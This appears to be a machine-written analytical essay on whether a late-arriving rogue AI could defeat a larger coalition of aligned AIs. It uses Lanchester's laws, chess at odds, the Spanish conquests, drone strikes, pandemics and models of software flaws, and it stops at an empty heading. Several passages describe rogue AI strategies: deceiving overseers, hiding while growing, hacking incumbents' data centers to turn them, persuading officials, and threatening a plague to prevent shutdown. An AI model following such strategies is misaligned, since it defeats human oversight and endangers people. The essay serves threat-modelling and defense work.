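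People can also design a community to resist a particular invader. Spragge and colleagues took a drug-resistant strain of *E. coli* from a patient's urine and compared its genes with those of 50 harmless gut strains to predict which groups of five would resist it best and worst. The drug-resistant strain was typically about a hundred times less abundant in the groups they expected to resist it best than in those they expected to resist it worst. To make the prediction, they needed the invader's genes but not a list of the available nutrients. Aligned AIs that came first might have comparable information about a later rogue AI from their experience with similar systems.

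Ecologists can also count a community as successful after it loses many of its members. The eastern United States still has its forests, for example, because oaks and other trees filled the gaps that the chestnuts left. Experiments on invasion usually weigh plants or count cells, and these totals can stay high despite many deaths. People couldn't accept this standard for themselves, since a civilization that kept control of its territory but lost a third of its people would have suffered a catastrophe.

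The invaders don't plan either, which makes ecology a poor guide to a rogue AI's chances. The blight fungus didn't choose to attack chestnuts, and the brown tree snake didn't choose an island with defenseless birds. Most introduced species fail because they happen to arrive somewhere that doesn't suit them. A rogue AI could study the incumbents and wait to act until it found its own equivalent of galactitol. The incumbents could search for such weaknesses first, but a more intelligent rogue might find some they had missed.

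## Can one smarter AI defeat a larger coalition of weaker ones?

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester derived rules for how much better a small army's soldiers must be to make up for being outnumbered. M. Osipov derived the same rules independently in Russia. These rules give a rough idea of how much more capable a rogue AI would have to be than incumbents who outnumber it 99 to 1.

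### Lanchester's two laws

When soldiers fight with spears, each can attack only one enemy at a time, and the rest of the larger army waits. If the soldiers on both sides are equally good, each army loses one soldier for every one it kills, so the larger army wins with the difference in numbers left over. Under this linear law, a side's strength is the number of its units multiplied by the effectiveness of each, so a lone unit needs to be more than 99 times as effective as each of its 99 enemies to win.

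With guns, everyone can fire at once. Let R be the rogue's units and C the coalition's, and let r and c be the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemy units. Then

dC/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −cC

It follows that rR² − cC² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger term at the start wins. This result is called the square law. Numbers count twice because a larger army fires more shots and each of its members receives fewer. With R = 1 and C = 99, the rogue wins only if r is more than 99², or 9,801, times c. If r and c are equal, the coalition destroys the rogue and loses about half a percent of one unit.

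The coalition gets this benefit only if its members fight together. If they fight one at a time, each duel reduces the rogue's rR² by c, and 99 duels reduce it by 99c, so the rogue again needs to be only 99 times as effective. If they fight in groups of ten, it needs to be about 980 times as effective.

The newcomer with $15 million in the earlier example had about 1/500,000 of the world's computing power. Under the square law, it would need to be about 250 billion times as effective per chip as everyone else to match them.

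Effectiveness here means the damage each unit does, and nobody knows how much extra intelligence increases it. Better technology can increase it greatly. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and artillery killed perhaps 12,000 enemy soldiers and lost about 50 of its own. But it was roughly half the size of the army it defeated, so the battle doesn't show that technology can overcome a hundredfold disadvantage in numbers.

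Neither law predicts real battles well. In historical data, the ratio of army sizes is a poor guide to who wins. Biologists have tested the square law on fighting ants, and it held in one study of meat ants and Argentine ants but not in one of fire ants. Analysts sometimes compromise between the two laws by raising each side's numbers to the power of 1.5, which would require the rogue to be about 985 times as effective.

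### Where the laws stop applying

Lanchester's equations assume that both sides know they are fighting and wear each other down. A surprise attack breaks that assumption. If the rogue disables 90 of the 99 units before anybody responds, only 9 are left, and the rogue needs to be 81 times as effective instead of 9,801 times.

The equations also treat a lost unit as destroyed, but a hacked data center can change sides. If the rogue quietly takes over 10 of the incumbents' 99 units, the ratio falls from 99:1 to about 8:1 (89 units against 11). The effectiveness the rogue needs under the square law then falls to about 65.

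A rogue AI can use deception to avoid a battle altogether. If the incumbents mistake it for an ordinary customer, they won't attack it. Even if they know it exists, they have to find it first. It might also win without a war of attrition, by persuading a head of government or stealing a weapon.

The square law is therefore a strong reason to expect a rogue AI to lose an open fight with the incumbents, but it is much weaker evidence if the rogue can avoid fighting openly. A smart rogue would presumably know this. The incumbents' numbers help them most if they can find the rogue early and force it to fight.

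### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They voted on each move after reading recommendations from four strong teenage players and arguing on a message board. Kasparov won in 62 moves over four months.

The World did much better than an average of its members would have. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, collected everybody's analysis in one place, and the voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Kasparov wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. Later computer analysis proved that the position was still a draw after move 50.

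The losing mistake came on move 54. Krush recommended pushing a pawn, and the other three advisers recommended two different queen moves between them. Either queen move would have kept the draw, so the coalition had found a good enough answer, but the voters failed to recognize it and chose the pawn push.

This is decent evidence that many weaker players can nearly match a much stronger one if somebody organizes them. But it is only one game, and Kasparov had helpers too. The rules of chess also remove most of the advantage of numbers, because 50,000 people still get only one move per turn. In a real conflict, they could guard 50,000 places at once. On the other hand, the World had days to discuss each move and could see everything its opponent did.

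### Winning without a rook

A strong player can also win with a smaller army. In chess at odds, one side starts without some of its pieces. Volunteers have adapted the free program Leela Chess Zero for this, and in November 2025 they tested it in Jerusalem against strong club players and masters. The humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move. The program moved quickly, played up to 12 games at a time and started most of them without a rook. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), it won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5. Every human who won played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured by another chess program.

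The program can give away more material in fast games. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), it played without its queen against opponents who lacked only a knight. Strong players, most of them international masters or grandmasters, played over 400 of these games, with three minutes per side plus a second per move. Only one player, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

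Extra time helps human chess players a great deal against a stronger engine. Leela Chess Zero estimates that when its engine started without a rook, humans played about 600 rating points better in slow games than in fast ones. A player rated 600 points above an opponent normally scores about 97 percent. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), also from Leela Chess Zero, reports that the grandmaster Awonder Liang, who started with an extra knight, won one game, drew seven and lost six. In the fastest part of the match, he won none of the ten games and lost six. Requiring people to approve what the incumbents' AI does would therefore be a bigger handicap in a conflict that lasts minutes than in one that lasts months.

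These results are strong evidence that the side with more material doesn't always win, but the handicaps are small compared with the one a late rogue AI would face. In the usual scoring, where a pawn is worth 1 point and a queen 9, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points, not counting the king. A player without a rook still has 34, so the opponent has only about 15 percent more material. A perfect player with only a king and a pawn would lose to any competent amateur with a full set.

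The program also depends on its opponents being human. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), searching further ahead improves its play at odds only up to a point. Beyond that, it starts to play like the strongest ordinary programs, which are worse at giving odds. A participant in the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) explains that the program looks for the trickiest move instead of the strongest one, and expects this to work less well against other programs. Against an equally strong program, it should lose nearly every game that it starts without a rook. A late rogue would mostly face other AI systems, which may not fall for tricks that work on people.

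A smarter player also does better if it has practiced playing from behind. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a version of the chess program trained to start with missing pieces. Playing without one of its knights, it beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 losses and 2 draws. A rogue AI could likewise rehearse fighting a much larger enemy, but the incumbents could use many more computers to rehearse catching it.

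Chess has fixed rules, and neither player can hide a piece or invent a new one. Real conflict gives a smarter side more ways to surprise its opponent, so a large difference in intelligence might matter more than it does in chess. But a real defender can also do things a chess player can't, such as cutting off the opponent's electricity.

### Trading training for thinking time

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured more directly how computing power affects the chance of winning. Jones trained about 200 AI players of different sizes at Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A player trained with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two thirds of the time.

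Jones noticed that a simple game gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing, and whoever draws the highest number wins. Each draw can be thought of as an idea, with the best idea deciding the game. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. If one side has 99 units and the other has 1, the larger side wins 99 percent of the time.

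He also varied how long the players could think during a game, and found that extra training could replace thinking time at a fairly good rate. A player trained with ten times as much computing could do as well with about a fifteenth of the computing for thinking. If that held over a wider range than he tested, an AI with about 50 times as much training could do as well with 1/99 of the thinking time.

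This would help a rogue that was small but better trained than its opponents. Most latecomers would be smaller and worse trained. Even one that stole the incumbents' best weights would only match their training.

Performance in Hex rose smoothly with computing power, without the sudden jumps that Jones had thought possible and that might mean a player had reached some key insight. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found regular improvement in Connect Four and Pentago too, though not at the same rate as in Hex. Jones warns that the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. A real conflict could contain a jump that no board game would reveal, such as a new weapon that only an AI above a certain level can design.

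### The Spanish conquests

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three historical examples of small groups beating enormous ones to argue that a small AI could take over much of the world without godlike technology. Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI and led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which unaligned AI kills nearly everyone.

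Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and over 200,000 of them lived in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and recruited its survivors. The city's residents then rose against him and drove him out with heavy losses. He came back with allies and captured the city in 1521.

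Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he ambushed and captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque of Portugal usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean from much richer states, some of which had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo credits these victories to somewhat better technology combined with strategic and diplomatic skill. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. The conquerors had learned from earlier conquests what they could get away with, while their victims had never met anyone like them.

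Some military historians think he understates the difference in technology. They point out that steel, horses and disciplined formations had existed in Europe and Asia for many centuries, so even a Roman legion would have had a great advantage over an Aztec army. If they are right, Cortés is a poor example of what a slight technological lead can do.

Others emphasize disease. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, from a history textbook, gives smallpox as much credit for the fall of Tenochtitlán as military resources and strategy. Smallpox had also killed an Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. After readers raised this objection, Kokotajlo added the caveat that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three long history books.

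He answers that even if disease had killed 90 percent of the Aztecs and Incas, the survivors would still have outnumbered the Spanish by hundreds or thousands to one. Smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage, and no plague helped Albuquerque. But a country that loses most of its people and leaders may lose a much larger share of its power than of its population, because nobody knows whose orders to follow. Disease probably made conquest much easier but was not enough to cause it. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, but no force of a few hundred foreigners conquered the continent.

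Local allies are a more serious problem for using Cortés as an example of one against many. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors in the final assault, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The two armies were roughly similar in size, and at least 98 percent of the winning one was native. Many of these warriors came from Tlaxcala, a rival state that hated the Aztecs. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies.

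This suggests that a rogue AI could get some incumbents to fight the others and end up in charge of whoever wins. It could offer a government at war better weapons, or a struggling company a way to beat its competitors. Kokotajlo draws much the same lesson, imagining that people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and that the advisers then turn out to be the real rulers.

But a late rogue would lack much of what Cortés had. His enemies had never seen a horse or a gun, whereas the incumbents would have used powerful AI for years. They would also have the better equipment, as the Spanish did. The advantage of surprise also fades. Inca armies got better at fighting cavalry with experience, and a rebellion led by Manco Inca wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though it came too late to save the empire.

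### Is six months too far behind?

In 2025 Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disagreed about how far behind the defenders can be and still hold out. They were discussing Vitalik Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*. Buterin argued that if the world's strongest AI could cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest could by then install air filters and disease sensors in people's buildings.

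Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a rival aligned superintelligence could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully. But he expected AI to improve so fast that a lead of six months would be "probably too big". If the aligned AI systems were that far behind, the unaligned one might think of a strategy they had missed, or sabotage their defenses. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he thought aligning its AI would delay a company by more than three months.

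Davidson replied that a six-month lag seemed fine, because taking over and building large physical infrastructure would both take years. If an unaligned AI needs three years to build enough factories and robots to win a war, an aligned AI that reaches the same level six months later still has two and a half years to respond.

The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast research and industry are moving. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the leader gains five years of progress at the old pace. If the number of robots doubles every year, the leader ends up with about 1.4 times as many as the follower, and if it doubles every month, 64 times as many. Davidson's answer is convincing if robots double yearly, but much less so if they double monthly.

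They also assume different things about what an attack requires. If the attacker has to build an army, the work is slow and somebody will probably notice it. If it needs only a clever idea and a small laboratory, only the defenders face years of construction, because they have to put filters in millions of buildings. Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the quick biological attack in *AI 2027*. He still thought humanity's position would be grim, because the unaligned AI in that scenario is more skilled and also starts from a stronger position.

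The AI gets those advantages by coming first and winning the trust of the US government and the company that built it. It can then control the projects that are supposed to protect people from it. Kokotajlo imagined it funding many impressive defenses but neglecting the few that would stop it. Davidson suggested asking human experts to list the 50 best defensive projects themselves, and treating any good idea the AI had left out as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on whether an omission was sinister, since companies neglect sensible projects all the time.

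A late rogue AI wouldn't start out trusted or in control of the defenses, and the aligned systems would be ahead of it. Kokotajlo wrote that the most powerful AI systems must always be aligned, but that it is "maybe OK" if less powerful ones aren't.

### How a latecomer could be ahead

It isn't obvious how a late rogue AI could be smarter than the incumbents, which have more computing to train with and more AI researchers looking for better methods. In year five of the worked example, incumbents that still put 2 percent of the world's computing into a training run would use about 10,000 times as many chips as the newcomer. To catch up, the newcomer would need algorithms about 10,000 times as efficient as theirs. At the past rate of algorithmic progress, that improvement would take about ten years.

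An outsider could still make the next great advance by luck. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* worried that it might be an insight that needs little computing and runs on a small cloud service. The incumbents would be more likely to find such an insight first, since they would have far more researchers, but they might overlook it or decide it was unsafe to use. A rogue AI that was better only at designing viruses, or at finding a certain kind of software flaw, might also do a lot of damage before the incumbents caught up.

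A late rogue could more plausibly be ahead if an incumbent built it. Suppose a leading company has run aligned AI for five years, and its newest and largest model turns out to be unaligned. That model would be smarter than every older system, and the other incumbents might be six months behind. Kokotajlo and Davidson's disagreement would then matter a great deal.

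## Can a cheap attack get around strong defenses?

A rogue AI that is neither smarter nor richer than the incumbents could still do enormous damage if attacking is much cheaper than defending. Suppose the incumbents have 10,000 sites to protect, such as power stations, water plants and laboratories, and it costs $1 million to make one site safe from a $1 million attack. The rogue has to pay for only one attack, but the incumbents don't know where it will come, so they have to spend $10 billion to protect every site. They therefore need 10,000 times as much money as the rogue. If they have only 99 times as much, they can protect 99 sites and must leave the other 9,901 open.

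More generally, the incumbents need Ng/a times the rogue's resources, where N is the number of sites, g is the resources needed to guard one site and a is the resources needed for an attack. This ratio is one way to measure the offense-defense balance, which is the resources a defender needs to stop an attack compared with those the attacker uses.

A late rogue might have so little money that the incumbents could afford even this rate. If each site needs a dollar of protection for every dollar the rogue could spend attacking it, protecting all 10,000 sites from the newcomer in the earlier example, which had $15 million, would cost $150 billion. That is about 15 percent of what the world now spends on AI chips and data centers in a year. But a rogue with the $3.3 billion that nobody froze after the Binance theft of October 2026 would raise the cost to $33 trillion, roughly what the United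 States produces in a year.

### Warning, shared defenses and retaliation

Guarding every site separately is usually a bad plan. If the incumbents tend to learn of an attack a few hours ahead, they could instead keep 50 mobile teams, each close enough to reach any of 200 sites in time. At $1 million per team, this would cost $50 million, so a 99-to-1 lead would be more than enough.

Societies deal with murder in a similar way. The police look for murderers because nobody could afford to put everyone in body armor. Kokotajlo used this example to argue that we sometimes have no choice but to hunt down attackers. He was replying to Buterin (2025), who in *My response to AI 2027* would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack.

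Some defenses cost far less per site when they protect many sites. If a software fix costs $1 million to write and $500 to install at each site, protecting 10,000 sites costs $6 million, so the incumbents need only six times as much money as a rogue with $1 million.

Retaliation can protect sites that have no guards. Suppose the rogue with $15 million could spend $1 million on an attack that would bring in $5 million. If the incumbents have a 90 percent chance of tracing the attack and shutting the rogue down, attacking leaves it with $1.9 million on average, compared with the $15 million it keeps by doing nothing.

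Deterrence works only on an attacker with something to lose. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, says the main reason armies rarely use biological weapons is that the disease might infect their own side. A rogue AI that wanted to eliminate humanity wouldn't have that worry. Buterin is more hopeful. He thinks a high chance of at least partial failure could deter an AI from attacking, but he has in mind an AI that already holds a powerful position. A rogue AI that arrives later and expects the incumbents to find it soon has much less reason to wait.

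The example also assumes that losing one site out of 10,000 is a disaster. If the rogue has to capture half of them, it must pay for 5,000 attacks, and the incumbents can stop it by protecting 5,001 sites. Each side then spends about $5 billion, so the rogue no longer has an advantage.

### Drones against bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small drones. One base was more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. The drones cost $600 to $1,000 each, or less than $120,000 in total, according to *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Ukraine says it damaged or destroyed 41 planes. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports of up to $7 billion in damage, about 60,000 times the price of the drones.

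The true ratio was probably much lower. American officials estimated that the drones hit at most 20 planes and destroyed about 10, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). The price of the drones also leaves out more than 18 months of planning and the pay of everyone involved. But if the damage was half what Ukraine's figures suggest and the whole operation cost $10 million, Russia would still have lost 350 times as much as Ukraine spent. Russia also can't easily replace the bombers, because they are no longer in production.

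These ratios compare the attacker's costs with the defender's losses. To judge whether defense was hopeless, we also need to know what preventing those losses would have cost. CSIS recommends stronger hangars, among other measures. If a shelter cost $5 million, Russia could have protected 100 planes for $500 million. That is far more than Ukraine spent, but a fraction of what Russia lost.

The strike also didn't give Ukraine control of anything. Even by Ukraine's count, it hit about a third of the planes that carry Russia's long-range cruise missiles, and Russia kept fighting.

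In the Red Sea, defenders stopped most of the cheap weapons, but at great expense. The Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking passing ships there in late 2023, and the US Navy used missiles costing a million dollars or more to shoot down drones costing tens of thousands at most. Firing was still worthwhile because a ship is worth far more than a missile, but each ship carries a limited number of missiles, and factories take a long time to replace them. The Houthis sank only a handful of merchant ships, yet many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa to avoid the risk. A rogue AI could likewise impose large costs on the incumbents without ever overcoming their defenses.

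### Pandemics and mirror life

Each drone can hit one plane, but a disease copies itself, so an attacker pays about the same whether it kills a thousand people or a hundred million. Covid-19, which nobody planned, killed millions and cost the world trillions of dollars. Air filters, early detection and vaccines could undo much of the attacker's advantage, but they have to reach billions of people.

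Bengio doubts that a majority of good AIs would necessarily beat a few bad ones, because a rogue AI can choose the kind of attack that most favors the attacker. His main example is biological weapons. The rogue AI could prepare in secret, and the defenders might not start looking for a cure until people were dying.

Such an attack would not necessarily kill everybody. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND describes testing, with two colleagues, the idea that no AI could cause human extinction. They concluded that a pandemic could plausibly do it, but that this would be very hard to achieve. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. This is good evidence against a quick extinction, though a disease that killed one person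 in a thousand would still kill 8 million.

Mirror life might be harder to contain. Proteins are made of amino acids, most of which can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form. A mirror bacterium would use the other, and immune systems that evolved alongside ordinary bacteria might do badly against it. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* about the danger of doing so.

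Buterin admits that his case for biological defenses doesn't cover mirror life or killer drones the size of mosquitoes. He argues that neither could give an AI a sudden, clean victory, and that it is easier to see how to defend against them. That makes a takeover somewhat less worrying, but a slower attack could still be catastrophic. Chestnut blight spread for decades, and foresters couldn't stop it. If some organism could do the same to people or crops, the incumbents' lead in computing would help only if they used it to prevent anyone from making the organism or to find a defense first.

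### When is winning in one domain enough?

The 2025 essay that warned about the legal limits on defensive AI also contains a "single domain theorem". If a rogue AI can beat the defenders in one domain, such as hacking or biology, and winning there is enough to take over, then it can take over however strong the defenders are elsewhere. This means that the "Swiss cheese" approach to safety, which layers imperfect defenses in the hope that their holes won't line up, fails if the attacker can go around all the layers.

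The theorem is true almost by definition, so its relevance depends on whether winning in one domain really is enough to take over. Suppose a rogue AI has an independent 20 percent chance of winning in each of three domains. If one win is enough, its chance of taking over is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. If it has to win in all three, the chance is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent.

Hacking alone is probably not enough to get around strong defenses at present. A rogue AI that broke into most of the world's computers could do terrible harm, but people could still cut the power, and the AI would need people to repair the machines. It would need them much less if robots did the physical work and it could hack the robots. A rogue AI that used disease to kill people would still need a way to run the power stations.

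Of the attacks that take few resources, persuasion comes closest to getting around strong defenses, because the people who control armies and data centers could hand them over. But an unaligned AI that came later would have to win over many of these people, and they would have AI advisers at least as capable as it is. Those who refused could also resist those who agreed.

Winning in one domain can help in the next, which makes the theorem more worrying. The essay describes an AI that escapes during training, persuades somebody to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again unless people obey. But this AI has to succeed at escaping, persuading, gaining control of a weapon and making people give in. If it has a 50 percent chance at each step, it completes all four only about 6 percent of the time. The example therefore counts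 against the theorem as much as for it, because defenders who are strong at any one step can stop the whole plan.

### Can strong defenses make up for weak ones?

Wei Dai, who criticized the strategy-stealing assumption, has similarly argued that if AI speeds up research in many fields at once, as he expects, a single technology that greatly favors attackers could be enough to cause extinction or destabilize the world. When Rob Wiblin raised this argument in a 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours, Buterin replied that one domain that favors attackers needn't be fatal, because domains that favor defenders can compensate. Cannons made castles useless, he said, but it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

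That example is unconvincing if warfare includes nuclear weapons. Nobody has a reliable defense against a large nuclear attack, and countries depend on the threat of retaliation instead. A secure computer also seems unlikely to help somebody who has already caught an engineered virus.

Buterin is right about attacks that have to pass through a well-defended domain first. Suppose a rogue can cause a pandemic only by breaking into a laboratory's computers. If better security cuts its chance of breaking in from 50 percent to 5 percent, the risk of that pandemic falls tenfold, even if medicine hasn't improved. Buterin says more broadly in the interview that fixing computer security would rule out every scenario in which an AI wins by hacking. But better computer security wouldn't stop a rogue that had persuaded a biologist to help.

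A weakness in one domain can also undermine defenses in another. In his later essay, Buterin gives three conditions for defenses against disease and drones to work. The AI must not control all the local authorities that run physical security. It must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once. And it must not control the news and public debate so completely that nobody wants to prepare. Weak defenses against hacking or persuasion could therefore ruin a good defense against disease. This position is closer to Dai's view than to what Buterin said in the interview.

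All three conditions are easier to meet against a rogue AI that arrives late. Unlike the AI in *AI 2027*, it would have to take the police, the networks and public opinion from incumbents already using them.

A commenter on the discussion Kokotajlo started objected to this approach because a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any plan people can think of. If so, any list of domains will be incomplete. This is a serious problem for people facing a much smarter AI. It is less serious for incumbents whose own AI is at least as smart as the rogue and can help write the list. They would still have to anticipate every important method, though, while the rogue needs to find only one they missed.

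### Hiding until it is strong enough

A rogue AI could also try to grow somewhere the incumbents aren't looking. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a hidden AGI that sets up robot factories that can build more factories, putting them underground or far from Earth if they would otherwise be too easy to find. It uses them to make itself smarter and to develop new weapons until one seems likely to work. Herd's AGI obeys its owner, but an unaligned one could follow the same plan on its own. Better network security wouldn't stop it, because it would no longer depend on anybody's network.

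The plan requires a lot of equipment. One commenter said that an early AGI would probably improve itself by doing AI research and training new models. For that it would need either a large cluster of commercial chips, which is hard to keep secret, or its own chip factories, which are among the most difficult things people have ever built. Herd accepted this and said the plan would have to wait until robots about as capable as people were on sale, but expected that within ten years. Another commenter noted that advanced chipmaking relies on crucial tools from companies in several countries, not just the machines of the Dutch company ASML, and thought a country starting alone might need decades to catch up.

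Electricity is another difficulty. An H100 chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the newcomer with 10,000 H100-equivalents would use about as much power as 10,000 American homes. It could perhaps disguise this as the power use of an ordinary business.

The newcomer couldn't match the incumbents while staying small. It started with about one part in 500,000 of the world's computing, so it would have to double 19 times to catch up, even if everyone else stopped growing. After 12 doublings it would still have less than 1 percent of the world's computing, but that would be about 40 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. With today's chips, it would need more electricity than Britain uses.

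One of Herd's critics also argued that growth needn't favor the attacker, because the defenders can grow exponentially too. Herd replied that decent people would again hesitate, for instance about turning the Moon into a weapons factory. Herd suspects that physics favors attackers, since releasing a lot of energy is easier than building something that survives it, but admits that nobody knows which side would have the advantage overall.

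The point about hesitation is weaker than it looks, because companies are already building data centers as fast as they can in the expectation of making money. They won't need a ruthless owner to make them expand, at least until expanding means doing something drastic. The point about energy is better, but it applies to any attacker that already has a weapon, whether or not it has spent years hiding.

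A small project is much easier to hide than an industry. Ukraine prepared its attack on the bombers for a year and a half without Russia stopping it. A rogue that needed only one laboratory for a few months might escape notice, while one that needed hundreds of factories for years probably wouldn't. If the incumbents had a 5 percent chance of finding a rogue each month, it would have about a 29 percent chance of staying hidden for two years and less than a 5 percent chance of staying hidden for five. A rogue would also become easier to find as it grew, which would lower its chances further.

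Current AI systems couldn't carry out a plan like this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged them incapable of causing humanity to lose control of AI. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and evading oversight. AI would probably have gained those skills by the time a later rogue AI appeared, but the incumbents' AI could then use the same skills to look for it.

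### Destroying the world and controlling it

Wrecking a civilization is easier than running one. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that he and his colleagues found four things an AI would need to do to cause human extinction. It would need to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that pose the threat, get people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating once people could no longer support it. A rogue AI that depends on human engineers for its electricity would shut itself down by killing them.

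The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI wouldn't need to hurry, because once people had permanently lost control, it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. This is a good reason not to treat a slow extinction as safe, but the AI has that time only if it takes control first. A rogue AI that releases a plague while the incumbents still hold the data centers could be shut down within days.

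A rogue AI that wants control has to choose its weapons carefully, because it needs working power stations and chip factories, and probably needs people until it has enough robots. If it only wants to destroy, it can use easier and cruder methods. Most goals don't call for destruction, since killing people and wrecking factories wouldn't help an AI make paperclips, for example. The exceptions are an AI built by somebody who wants everyone dead, as Dai feared, and a rogue AI that expects to lose whatever it does.

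A rogue AI can gain some control with a purely destructive weapon by threatening to use it. If the incumbents believe that it will release a plague, they may find it sensible to give up a small share of what they have to prevent this, as in Christiano's example of a smaller group that threatens to destroy the world. A rogue that couldn't survive the collapse of the electricity grid could still demand chips, money or legal protection in return for leaving the grid alone.

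The history of nuclear weapons suggests that such demands have limits. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it couldn't make the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe. North Korea's bombs haven't won it any territory. Nuclear threats seem much better at deterring an attack than at forcing another country to give something up, partly because everyone can see that using the weapon would be disastrous for the country making the threat.

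A rogue AI might need only the easier kind of threat. It could threaten to release a disease if anyone tried to shut it down. The incumbents might then leave it running even after they had found it, which would give it time to grow. They could offer to let it keep its existing chips but no more, while they worked on a vaccine. The threat would weaken as the vaccine got closer, so the rogue AI might demand that they stop the work, or might attack before they finished.

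## How far can aligned AI harden the world against attack?

Hardening means making software, infrastructure and public health harder to attack, whoever the attacker is. The incumbents can start before a rogue AI exists, and they don't need to know where it is. Hardening can also weaken a rogue's threats, because a disease that can't spread is no use for blackmail. But hardening takes a long time, and a half-finished defense may leave an attacker plenty of openings.

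### Why searching for flaws helps attackers at first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to an attacker's chances when both sides spend more. One of their main examples is the zero-day, a software flaw that an attacker has found and the defenders haven't. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them, and the defenders find and fix D. If both sides search at random, the defenders have already fixed a fraction D/N of whatever the attacker finds. Until one side has found everything, the attacker can therefore expect to have

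S = A(1 − D/N)

zero-days. If there are 1,000 flaws and each side finds 100, the attacker has 90 zero-days, because the two sides have mostly found different flaws. If each finds 500, the attacker has 250. If each finds 900, the attacker is back to 90, and once the defenders have found all 1,000 it has none. Better AI for both sides therefore helps the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and helps the defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of armies defending a border. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as good as a wall along half of it, because an army can walk around half a wall.

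A large lead in resources reduces the danger without changing this pattern. If the incumbents find 99 flaws for every one a rogue AI finds, the rogue can expect at most about 2.5 zero-days instead of 250. To lower that number to 0.1, the incumbents have to find 99 percent of all flaws. A few zero-days can be enough for a serious attack. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant, used four.

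The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that extra effort always finds flaws at the same rate, and that nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to the first two assumptions. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defenders do better.

New flaws are a bigger problem. Suppose programmers add 1,000 flaws a year and defenders fix half of the existing ones each year. The number of flaws then settles at about 2,000. If AI lets programmers write ten times as much code of the same quality, the number settles at about 20,000, unless defenders also fix a larger share each year. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automated tools would clearly favor defenders in the long run if the tools found a large majority of flaws, and found them faster than new ones appeared.

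The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defenders know about it. In practice somebody has to write a fix, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it.

Some defenses never catch up with the attacker. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting. Nine percent of the missiles get through, so about 1 hits the ship if the attacker fires 10, and about 90 hit if it fires 1,000. The attacker keeps gaining as both sides add missiles, because the interceptors would probably get in each other's way if the ship fired too many at once. Fraudulent emails may be more like missiles than like software flaws, since catching one doesn't stop the next. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave diseases and this kind of fraud to future work.

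### Project Glasswing

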